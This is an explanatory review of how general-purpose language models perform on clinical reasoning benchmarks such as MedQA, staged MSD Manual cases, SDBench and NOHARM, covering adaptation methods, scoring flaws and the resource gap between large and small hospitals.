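# General-purpose language models in clinical and biomedical reasoning: their errors, and the gap between the largest models and institutions with few resources

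## Language models, medical tests and ways of adapting a model

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. It can do many jobs, from writing code to summarising a hospital letter, without special training for each. Clinicians have begun to use such models in routine work. Some type questions into public services such as ChatGPT, and others use tools inside the electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's notes, test results and treatment (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026, *Medmarks*).

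Language models now answer most medical exam questions correctly, but they still make mistakes on open cases, which come without a list of possible answers and where a wrong recommendation can hurt a patient. The most capable models run on the computers of a few large companies. A small hospital that wants a model suited to its own patients may have neither the computers nor the staff to make one, and may not know whether the law allows it.

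### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are numbers called parameters or weights. Small models have a few billion parameters, and large ones have hundreds of billions. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

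During training, developers feed the network text that already exists and nudge the weights so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Gema, Daines and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of LLaMA for the Clinical Domain*, write the goal as finding the weights Φ that maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $x$ is any input that goes with the text, such as a question. Much of the training described below maximises this same sum. What varies is the text, and how many of the weights may move.

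Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses text from across the internet. Developers then refine the model with examples of good answers and with rewards for better ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes much recent progress to this later work and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. None of these methods guarantees a true answer, because a model can still assign a high probability to a fluent sentence that gives the wrong dose.

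The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send text to the model over the internet and get text back. A hospital needs no special hardware to use one, but whatever its staff type leaves the hospital, and they cannot inspect or alter the network. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it. Patients' text can then stay in the hospital, but the hospital has to provide the hardware. Warner and colleagues used up to eight H100s, costly Nvidia data-centre chips, to run the open-weight models they tested. Medical papers often call closed models "black-box" and open-weight models "white-box".

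In 2024, closed models were far ahead of anything a hospital could easily run. *MedAdapter* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's closed model GPT-4 answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight LLaMA 3 answered 28% correctly. That gap reflects size as well as openness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only several months. But these open-weight models tend to be large, so part of a hospital's problem is now running a good model rather than getting one.

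### Four kinds of medical test

Most of the familiar scores come from multiple-choice exam questions. An invented example describes a 34-year-old woman who has lost weight and cannot bear heat, with trembling hands and bulging eyes. It asks whether the likely cause is an antibody against the TSH receptor, mitochondria, double-stranded DNA or the acetylcholine receptor. The answer is the TSH receptor, because she has Graves' disease, which overstimulates the thyroid. For MedQA, the standard collection of such questions, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered 12,723 in English from real and mock papers for the US medical licensing exam, along with larger sets in Chinese. They cut the English questions to four options by deleting a wrong answer at random. Their best system scored 36.7% on the English questions, where guessing gives 25%. Frontier models,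 the most capable at a given date, now get nearly all of them right.

A question like this tests some reasoning as well as recall, since the reader has to get from the symptoms to the disease and from the disease to the antibody. But the examiner has already picked out the findings that matter and included the right answer in a list, and a doctor has neither advantage. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* that licensing exams "fundamentally misrepresent the demands of clinical reasoning". Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) add in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the questions often lack context a clinician would need. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on a ward, though a low score is still a good reason to distrust it.

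A staged vignette presents a case in steps. Suppose a man of 58 becomes breathless two days after a long flight. The tester gives the history and examination findings and asks which conditions on a list could explain them; the correct answers include a clot in the lung and a heart attack. The tester then asks which tests to order, reveals a scan that shows the clot, and asks for the diagnosis and then the treatment. Rao and colleagues took 29 such cases from the MSD Manual, a reference work for doctors. With each new question they showed the model the whole earlier exchange, including its own answers, and they gave full credit only when a reply included every correct option and no incorrect one.

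This format shows at which step a model goes wrong, which an exam does not. But the case is still simpler than real practice, because the model receives the scan whether or not it asked for it and does not have to draw the story out of a frightened patient. AgentClinic, part of the Medmarks collection, addresses some of this by having a second model play the patient. By default, the model being evaluated has 20 turns to ask questions and order tests before it must name a diagnosis.

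Open questions have no list of answers, so the grader needs a rubric. Suppose a woman writes that one side of her husband's face has drooped and his speech has been slurred since breakfast, and asks whether to let him sleep it off. A rubric might give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance at once and 5 for telling her to note when the symptoms began, and take away 8 for suggesting aspirin, which is dangerous if he is having a stroke caused by bleeding. A reply that tells her to call an ambulance at once but also suggests aspirin would score 2 out of 15, or 13%.

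HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, scores responses to 5,000 conversations against written criteria. Warner and colleagues describe how 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote these criteria. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses HealthBench data with about 11 criteria per conversation, and a language model marks each one as met or not met. This format can catch omissions, which multiple-choice questions rarely do, and it can reward a model for asking the user a question before answering.

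HealthBench's weak point is its use of a language model as the judge. Ren and colleagues warn that grades vary with the model that gives them, and Warner and colleagues replaced the usual judge, GPT-4.1, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so their scores and OpenAI's may not be strictly comparable. Rao and colleagues object that benchmarks of this type use language models to generate both the cases and the rubrics. That seems only half right for HealthBench, because a model generated most of the conversations but, according to Warner and colleagues, physicians wrote the rubrics. Most of the conversations are also with patients, so a good score is weaker evidence of how well a model advises doctors.

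Prediction tasks based on patient records compare a model's answer with the outcome in the record. For example, a model might be given the admission note of an 81-year-old woman with pneumonia, confusion and low blood pressure, and asked whether she will die during this stay. Gema and colleagues used five such tasks: predicting death in hospital, length of stay, more than seven days on a ventilator, diagnoses (1,266 possible codes) and procedures (711). The usual score is the AUROC. For death in hospital, it is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 50%.

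Here the text comes from real, unedited notes, with abbreviations and broken sentences. But the outcome may depend on things nobody wrote down. Gema and colleagues give the example of insurance, which can strongly affect how long a patient stays but seldom appears in notes. A doctor also can't tell from a good forecast of death what to do about it. Ren and colleagues tried to test decisions more directly with MR-Bench, which they built from hospital data. They found that models that do well on exams do markedly worse on it.

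### Seven ways to adapt a model

Domain adaptation is any method that makes a general-purpose model work better in one field. The methods range from rewording the prompt to training a new model, and the more extensive ones need more data and access.

Prompting changes only the instructions, for instance by telling the model to reason step by step or by showing it a few solved cases. It needs at most a handful of examples and works on both closed and open-weight models. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches guidelines, drug databases or the patient's own record and places the passages it finds before the question. This requires a good document collection but no access to the model's weights. Retrieval does not always help. Shi and colleagues report that one medical retrieval system raised GPT-3.5's MedQA score from 61.5% to 64.4% but lowered GPT-4's from 83.9% to 82.8%.

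One can also have the model answer the same question several times and choose among the answers. Choosing by majority vote requires no training data. MedAdapter instead trains a small second model to score the answers, using a set of questions with known answers. It uses only the text that the large model produces, so it also works with closed models, whose weights are not available.

The remaining methods change what the network computes, and a hospital normally needs the weights to use them. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It requires examples of the task, such as notes paired with the correct diagnosis codes. Full fine-tuning uses the same kind of examples, usually thousands of them, but adjusts every weight and so takes much more computing power. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer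 has to upload the training examples. Shi and colleagues list the objections for a hospital: the risk to patients' privacy, the price, and the few settings the customer can control.

Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on a large body of text from one field. The text doesn't need labels. Gema and colleagues used 2.65 million discharge summaries and radiology reports, and one project in Ren and colleagues' survey used records that followed 3.5 million patients' care over time. Most groups update all the weights at this stage, but Gema and colleagues used LoRA. It can be combined with continued pretraining because it determines how much of the network changes, not what text the model learns from.

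Training from scratch uses no part of an existing model. The developer needs a vast body of text and full control of the process. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading general-purpose system at hundreds of millions of dollars. A smaller model for one hospital system costs far less, but it starts without the broad knowledge that others have already paid to train into existing models.

### Where the worry about unequal institutions comes from

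In 2024 Shi and colleagues wrote that the rapid growth of models "exacerbates the existing disparity between resource-abundant and resource-scarce biomedical institutions", especially because patient information is so private. They cited Gema and colleagues, who had predicted a year earlier that the cost of retraining ever larger models would widen the gap between rich and poor research institutions in general. Gema and colleagues in turn cited a 2022 tutorial on language processing by Ruder, Pfeiffer and Vulić. Neither medical paper measured the disparity, but it is a reasonable premise, and both papers use it to motivate a cheaper method.

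Gema and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that the gap can narrow. They continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model of 2023, on hospital notes. They used LoRA, training a number of parameters equal to 0.12% of the model's total, which took one graphics processor less than a day. Updating all the weights took four processors about two days, and the resulting model was barely better at predicting the next token in unseen notes (perplexity of 2.21 against 2.24, where lower is better).

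After a second LoRA step for each prediction task, the model adapted with LoRA reached an average AUROC of 76.1%, against 72.7% for the best of four older and much smaller clinical models. The fully fine-tuned model scored 58.9%, but the group lacked the computing power to train more than its last layer for these tasks, so the comparison does not establish that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The result does show that a university group with one good processor could beat the earlier specialised models, although all the notes came from Massachusetts. A clinic with neither such a processor nor an archive of digital notes could not have used this method.

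The seriousness of the disparity therefore depends on what models get wrong, what adaptation costs and how much it helps. Four benchmarks examine the errors. Rao and colleagues, most of them at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, locate errors by stage of the case. NOHARM examines harmful advice on real consultations. A study at New York University (NYU) compares general-purpose models with clinical AI tools, the products that companies build on language models for doctors. Medmarks helps to separate the effect of a model's size from that of medical training. Privacy law in the United States and Europe, along with figures on costs and hospital budgets, helps explain why a small institution may be unable to adapt a model even when it wants to. Evidence on the benefit of adaptation comes from NYU's Lang1 and Germany's DeFineMed, which train on medical text, from MedAdapter, and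 from Fed-MedLoRA, a way for hospitals to train a model together without pooling their records. Many clinics will instead rent a closed model without adapting it, and trials in Kenya and Nigeria have tested the effects of doing so.

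## Errors at each step of a clinical case: the Mass General Brigham study

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors draw it up early, order tests to narrow it, and then settle on a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. Rao and colleagues tested language models on each of these steps in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's announcement of the study, every model named the right disease more than 90% of the time once it had all the findings, but failed to give an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

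If that contrast is real, a model is least reliable when a doctor has the least information about the case. But some of the contrast comes from how the group marked the answers.

### Twenty-one models and 29 cases

The 21 general-purpose models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ranged from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The group finished its analysis in December 2025, so the results do not cover later models such as GPT-5.5. Each model worked through the 29 MSD Manual cases three times, for a total of 16,254 responses across all models.

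The questions fell into five domains: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing (which tests to order), final diagnosis, management (how to treat the patient) and miscellaneous reasoning questions. Medical students compared the replies with the Manual's answer key, with one student grading each reply. Rao and colleagues turned off web search and left off any reasoning settings a model offered. Some of the newer models therefore ran below their full capability, and the group describes the results as a baseline.

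### The PrIME-LLM score

The group wanted a single score that would fall when a model did well in some domains and badly in others. They called it PrIME-LLM (Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs). To compute it, they plot the model's accuracy in each of five domains, from 0 to 1, on separate axes that extend from a common centre, 72 degrees apart. Joining the points gives a five-sided figure. The score is the area of this figure divided by the area for a model with perfect accuracy in every domain.

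Two neighbouring axes with accuracies $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$ enclose a triangle of area $\tfrac{1}{2}a_i a_{i+1}\sin 72^\circ$. The constants cancel in the division, which leaves

$$\text{PrIME-LLM}=\frac{a_1a_2+a_2a_3+a_3a_4+a_4a_5+a_5a_1}{5}$$

Here are three invented models, each with an average accuracy of 80%:

| Invented model | Differential | Testing | Final diagnosis | Management | Miscellaneous | PrIME-LLM |
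|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Model B is far more lopsided than model A but scores slightly higher because its two weak domains are next to each other. Model C has the same five accuracies as B in a different order and scores five points lower. The score therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the axes, and a more balanced model does not reliably score higher. This matters for the real results because the two weakest domains, differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing, are neighbours if the axes follow the order in which the group lists them.

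A model's PrIME-LLM score is roughly the square of its average accuracy. Across the 21 models, overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, while PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 64% to 78%. Rao and colleagues argue from this wider spread that ordinary accuracy hides important differences, but squaring alone would produce about the same spread, since 0.81 squared is 0.66 and 0.90 squared is 0.81. The models also rank almost identically on the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The accuracies in the separate domains are more useful for finding where models go wrong.

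### Scores by model and by step

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest PrIME-LLM scores, at 78%. Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-4.5 scored slightly lower, and many of the differences among these six models were not statistically significant. The article's abstract lists Gemini 1.5 Flash as the lowest scorer, at 64%, but a passage in the results lists Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer versions generally scored higher than older ones from the same developer. The 11 models optimised for reasoning averaged 76%, compared with 67% for the other ten.

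Nearly every model did best on final diagnosis. GPT-4o scored 12 percentage points higher on final diagnosis than on diagnostic testing, DeepSeek V3 15 points higher, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 16. Scores on differential diagnosis were lower than those on testing, even for the newest models. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, scored 5 points lower.

The group also fitted a regression to all the models' answers, with testing questions as the baseline. Accuracy was 13 points higher for final diagnosis, 8 higher for miscellaneous questions, 5 higher for management and 8 lower for differential diagnosis, which was therefore 21 points below final diagnosis.

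Images do not seem to have lowered the models' scores. Of the 18 models that could read images, seven scored 6 to 10 points higher on questions with a scan or other image than on text-only questions, and the other 11 showed no significant difference. The questions with images may have been easier. The patient's sex made no consistent difference to the scores.

### How much of the gap comes from the marking

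A gap of 21 points is much smaller than the gap of at least 70 points in the hospital's announcement, where over 90% of final diagnoses were right but under 20% of differentials were. The announcement uses what Rao and colleagues call the failure rate, which gives no credit for a partly correct list. The accuracies used for the polygon must be scored more leniently, because a model with 20% on differentials and perfect marks in everything else would have a PrIME-LLM score of only 68%. Grok 4 scored 78%, so it must have had at least 45% on differentials.

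All-or-nothing marking is harshest on long lists. If a question offers eight conditions and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole list right with probability $0.8^8$, or 17%, and fail 83% of such questions. A question about the final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so a model of the same quality would do far better on it. The marking could therefore produce most of the contrast in the announcement, but not all of it, since a gap remains under the more lenient measure.

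The answer key is also open to dispute, because two competent doctors may agree that a patient has a clot in the lung and still disagree about which other conditions belonged on the first list of possible diagnoses. The group had no clinicians take the test and says it did not design the study for comparison with humans, so a failure rate of 80% might be much worse than a doctor's or not very different.

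Results for early diagnosis were more favourable in a study of real emergency patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston graded an OpenAI reasoning model at three moments, from triage in the emergency room to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model was o1, one of the 21 that Rao and colleagues tested. It gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The difference amounts to about nine of the 76 patients.

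These results are compatible because a model can name the right disease early and still fail to reproduce an expert's full list. Which matters more depends on the patient. Missing a rare, mild condition may do little harm, but if the condition is dangerous, clinicians might not order the test that would find it. NOHARM examines omissions of that kind.

### Do models settle on one answer too early?

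According to Rao and colleagues, the differentials are weak because models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and revise them. Doctors also make the mistake of settling on an answer too early, which they call premature closure.

If premature closure explains the errors, the models' lists should be too short, but the article's main results don't separate lists that left a condition out from those that included one too many. Premature closure should also damage later answers, especially because each new prompt contained the model's own earlier replies. Yet the final diagnoses were nearly all correct, so the models can rarely have fixed on a wrong disease and stuck to it. They may have fixed early on one disease that was usually the right one, or they may have recognised the cases, which are publicly available and may have been in their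 training data.

The reasoning models write out before answering provides more direct evidence. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, gave o1 the 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set. It got 63 wrong. After setting aside faulty questions, two reviewers read the reasoning behind the remaining 37 errors and sorted them by type. In 11, the model had given too much weight to the wrong findings. For example, it focused on one 76-year-old man's exposure to asbestos and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and long history of heavy smoking, which pointed to lung cancer. Another 11 were errors in choosing treatment, nine were errors in diagnostic reasoning, and six were mistakes about ethics or statistics.

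Only one of o1's 37 errors was premature closure, which the reviewers classified under treatment. On the same questions, they found one case among GPT-4.5's 22 errors, three among o3-mini's 19 and three among DeepSeek-R1's 23. These counts are weak evidence against premature closure as the main cause of error. An exam question supplies all the findings at once, so a model has less opportunity to stop looking too early. Distinguishing premature closure from overrating one finding also takes judgement, and Liu and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

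Liu and colleagues traced o1's 63 wrong answers back to the original question banks and found that 14 of the questions lacked a necessary figure. Another 12 contained ambiguities that the banks had since corrected. One of these described a baby with a heart murmur, and the expected answer was a specific deletion on chromosome 22. The corrected version adds that the baby's muscles spasm when someone takes the blood pressure, which points to the deletion rather than to the mother's drinking during pregnancy.

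Leaving out these 26 questions raises o1's accuracy from 95% to 97%. This is only a rough correction, because the group did not check the questions that o1 got right. Neither o1 nor o3-mini pointed out a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26, though a doctor asked to interpret a missing graph would normally mention that it was missing. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, flagged problems in six.

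*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this kind of failure, mARC-QA. Its 100 multiple-choice questions each suggest a familiar answer and include a detail that rules it out. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which often raises the question of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Other questions put a test result near the usual threshold for treatment and then give a reason why the threshold doesn't apply. In 53 questions, one option is to seek more information before acting.

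Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each), and o1 (48%). On a question about a patient with amputated limbs, o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff that does not exist.

To test whether the models were less confident in their wrong answers, the group asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. They used agreement among the 15 answers as a measure of confidence and calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the worst possible score on that question. Even the best models were overconfident, and the smaller ones were more so. A hospital therefore can't assume an answer is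 right because the model repeats it.

Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit errors from models, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary patients. Some of the questions were also hard for physicians. On 20 of them, most physicians answered incorrectly, and on those 20 DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% correct and the physicians 36%. The results are also limited to models from 2024 and early 2025. The test does show that those models often followed a familiar pattern despite a detail that should have stopped them. This resembles premature closure, but following a familiar pattern may be a better description of the problem, since it does not require the model to have started with an open list of possible diagnoses.

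### Mistakes that different models share

Asking a second model could help a clinic catch some of these errors. Liu and colleagues found that, on the 37 sound questions o1 got wrong, o3-mini was right on 49%, GPT-4.5 on 41% and DeepSeek-R1 on 38%. But someone would still have to decide which model to believe, and several models often got the same question wrong.

Newer models show a similar pattern in genetics. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, with their reasoning modes on. Half of the 100 questions came from a published revision book, and the researchers wrote the other half for the study. Each model answered every question in English and in Turkish, and 977 of the 1,000 answers were correct. Accuracy was about the same on the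 new questions (97.0%) as on the published ones (98.4%), which is some evidence that the models had not merely memorised the book.

The 23 errors were on 12 questions, two of which had five errors each. One of those two was to name the smallest human chromosome. Every wrong answer was chromosome 22, as the numbering suggests, but sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 is smaller.

The other concerned Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mothers can pass to their sons without having it themselves. A woman whose mother is certainly a carrier has a 1 in 2 chance of being one. She has three unaffected sons. If she is a carrier, each son had a 1 in 2 chance of escaping the disease, so the chance that all three would is 1 in 8. If she is not, they would all be unaffected. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

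$$P(\text{carrier}\mid\text{three unaffected sons})=\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac18}{\frac12\cdot\frac18+\frac12\cdot 1}=\frac19$$

All five wrong answers to this question were the same. Three other questions had two wrong answers each, and these also matched. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues take this as a sign that models from different companies have learned similar associations or trained on overlapping text, so agreement between them is poor evidence that an answer is correct.

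That seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. The group noticed the pattern afterwards, in five questions, and calls the analysis exploratory. With only three wrong options per question, two errors will often match by chance, and a pair may come from one model that answered in both languages. The two questions with five errors are the strongest evidence, because at least three of the five models must have got each of them wrong. There is firmer support for the narrower practical conclusion that genetics clinics should calculate carrier risks with a formula or dedicated software.

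### Systems that ask for the information

The MSD Manual cases supply each test result at a set point, whatever the model asked for. Microsoft's *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, instead requires the system to request information. Each case starts with a short summary that does not give away the diagnosis. The system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A software "gatekeeper" holds the full case and releases only what the system requests. At the end, a judge rates the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the estimated cost of the tests.

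Microsoft's MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that directs one or more general-purpose models to act as a panel of clinicians who discuss what to ask next and revise their hypotheses as results arrive. The company published the work in *Science* on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version of MAI-DxO that economised on tests still scored 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems.

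This is a serious reply to the claim that models cannot handle the early part of a case. A system that fixed on the wrong disease after reading a short summary would have little reason to order the tests that reveal the right one. But the benchmark scores only the final diagnosis and the cost, not the quality of the differential along the way. MAI-DxO also supplies from outside some of the discipline that Rao and colleagues found models lacked on their own. It is less clear how much the orchestrator contributes. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), much of the improvement in the study came from stronger underlying models, and the orchestrator added a further gain. The best results used GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

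The comparison with doctors favors the system because the physicians were generalists working alone on cases that KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes as highly unusual and confusing. Such patients usually go to specialists or to a team, and Microsoft tested neither. The emergency cases are a fairer match for generalists, and the gap there is smaller but still large.

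The simulation leaves out other difficulties. When the system orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. Nobody has to get a history from a confused patient or decide what to do while a test is pending. No one receives treatment, so the scores do not measure whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, starting with triage in the emergency department's waiting room. Researchers there will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The company gave no start date when it announced the results in October 2026.

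## Harm in advice on real consultations: the NOHARM benchmark

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of error in advice on real patients' cases: errors of omission, where the advice leaves out something the patient needs, such as a test for a dangerous condition, and errors of commission, where it recommends something inappropriate, such as a drug that is dangerous for this patient. NOHARM stands for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine. The group posted the paper in December 2025 and released a thorough revision in July 2026. In the revision, the best general-purpose model gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 8.9% of cases, and the worst did so in 24.6%.

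### How the group built the test

In an electronic consultation, a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient, and the specialist reads the chart and replies without seeing the patient. Wu and colleagues began with 16,399 of these exchanges from Stanford Health Care in California. They dropped older exchanges and those without a reply, which left 4,356. Three physicians then read random samples from ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology, and picked 149 cases that had enough detail and mattered clinically. They altered ages, test results and other inessential details to protect the patients' identities.

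Specialists reviewed each case and excluded it if any of them objected. The final set has 100 cases, ten per specialty. In 61% of cases, the reviewers slightly adjusted the recommendations or filled in missing details, so the cases are a little tidier than the originals. A language model then proposed 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history. The specialists chose ten that would make the case read differently without affecting the right advice, which produced 1,000 variants.

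To list the actions a doctor might take, the group next asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on every case, and got 17,278 suggestions. A physician, helped by two of the models, merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 distinct actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. The full panel had 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists.

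Raters score each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 to 9 means a doctor should take the action, 1 to 3 means a doctor should not, and 4 to 6 is uncertain. The further the rating is from the midpoint, the more harm a mistake could do. Leaving out an action rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, could cause severe harm. The potential harm is moderate for ratings of 8 and 2, and mild for 7 and 3. An action counts as severe only if all three raters rate it that way; otherwise it counts as moderate.

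The three ratings fell within two points of each other on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This is good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how bad a mistake would be, because the whole range from mild to severe spans only two points, from 7 to 9. Requiring unanimity for the severe category partly makes up for this.

### One invented case, scored

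Suppose a family doctor writes to a haematologist about a man of 67 who has become anaemic from lack of iron. He feels well apart from some tiredness, but the iron tablets upset his stomach, and the doctor asks which others to try. At his age, the iron may be going into a slowly bleeding bowel cancer, so the most important advice is about something the doctor did not ask. A short version of the rubric might look like this:

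| Possible action | Rating | Harm from a mistake | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the bowel with a camera | 9 | Severe | 24 | Left out | Recommended |
| Test for coeliac disease | 8 | Moderate | 8 | Recommended | Left out |
| Switch to a gentler iron tablet | 8 | Moderate | 8 | Recommended | Recommended |
| Repeat the blood count in a month | 7 | Mild | 1 | Recommended | Left out |
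| Give a blood transfusion now | 2 | Moderate | 8 | Recommended | Recommended |

The weights of 1, 8 and 24 are the ones Wu and colleagues use. Let $G$ be the total weight of the appropriate actions a reply recommends, $M$ the weight of the appropriate actions it misses, and $B$ the weight of the inappropriate actions it recommends. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{G}{G+B},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{G}{G+M},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2G}{2G+B+M}$$

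Commissions lower precision and omissions lower recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low.

Reply A has $G=17$, $B=8$ and $M=24$, which gives a precision of 17/25, or 68%, a recall of 17/41, or 41%, and an F1 of 52%. Reply B has $G=32$, $B=8$ and $M=9$, which gives a precision of 80%, a recall of 78% and an F1 of 79%. Reply A includes three of the four appropriate actions and reply B only two, but B's two include the one that could save the man's life. The real scoring lowers A's score further, because any severe error reduces the score for the whole case to zero.

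The scoring also gives half credit for a partly covered action, gives an uncertain action a third of the weight of a mild one, and lowers recall for long replies. To mark a reply, one version of Google's Gemini picks out the actions and matches them to the rubric, and another checks the result. On 1,410 sample judgements, the software agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

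Having physicians rate thousands of actions is slow, so some researchers have tried using models to judge harm. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five open-weight models score answers to exam questions for seven kinds of harm. One of the five had also written the answers. The models' scores differed widely. One model's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, and another's scores for factual harm were 0.4 times the average. Taking the median of the five scores reduces the effect of such differences, but it can't show that the median is right. In NOHARM, physicians rate the harm and models only decide whether a reply mentions an action, which is easier.

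### Rates of potentially severe errors

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, chart the results of the July version for 20 general AI models and four clinical AI tools. The tools had the lowest rates, at 2.9% to 5.4%. Some of the other results were:

| Model | Weights | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 8.9% |
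| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 13.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | Open | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Open | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 15.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 20.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Open | 21.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 24.6% |

Another 2026 version of the article covers 28 models and puts the highest rate at 22.6%.

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. The 1,100 versions come from only 100 patients, and a model that fails on one version of a case tends to fail on the others. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions of the same case at roughly 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions per case and a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent cases they are worth is about

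$$\frac{1100}{1+10\rho}$$

which is between 116 and 183. A rate of 13% then has a margin of error of about five or six points either way. GPT-5.5 is very probably safer on this test than Llama 4 Maverick, but the table can't establish that Gemini got worse between versions 2.5 and 3.1. Nor does it show much of a difference between MedGemma 27B, which is small enough for a hospital to run on modest hardware, and several far larger models.

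Errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and their share was larger in weaker models. For comparison, the group scored a reply that only reassures the patient and recommends nothing. This reply could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, according to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), an announcement by the company whose clinical tool ranked first.

Doing nothing is severely harmful in only 37 of 100 cases, so in most of the others no single action was rated severely harmful to miss by all three raters. A model with a severe harm rate of 24.6% and the usual share of omissions would have missed an essential action in about 20 of those 37 cases. GPT-5.5 would have done so in about seven of them.

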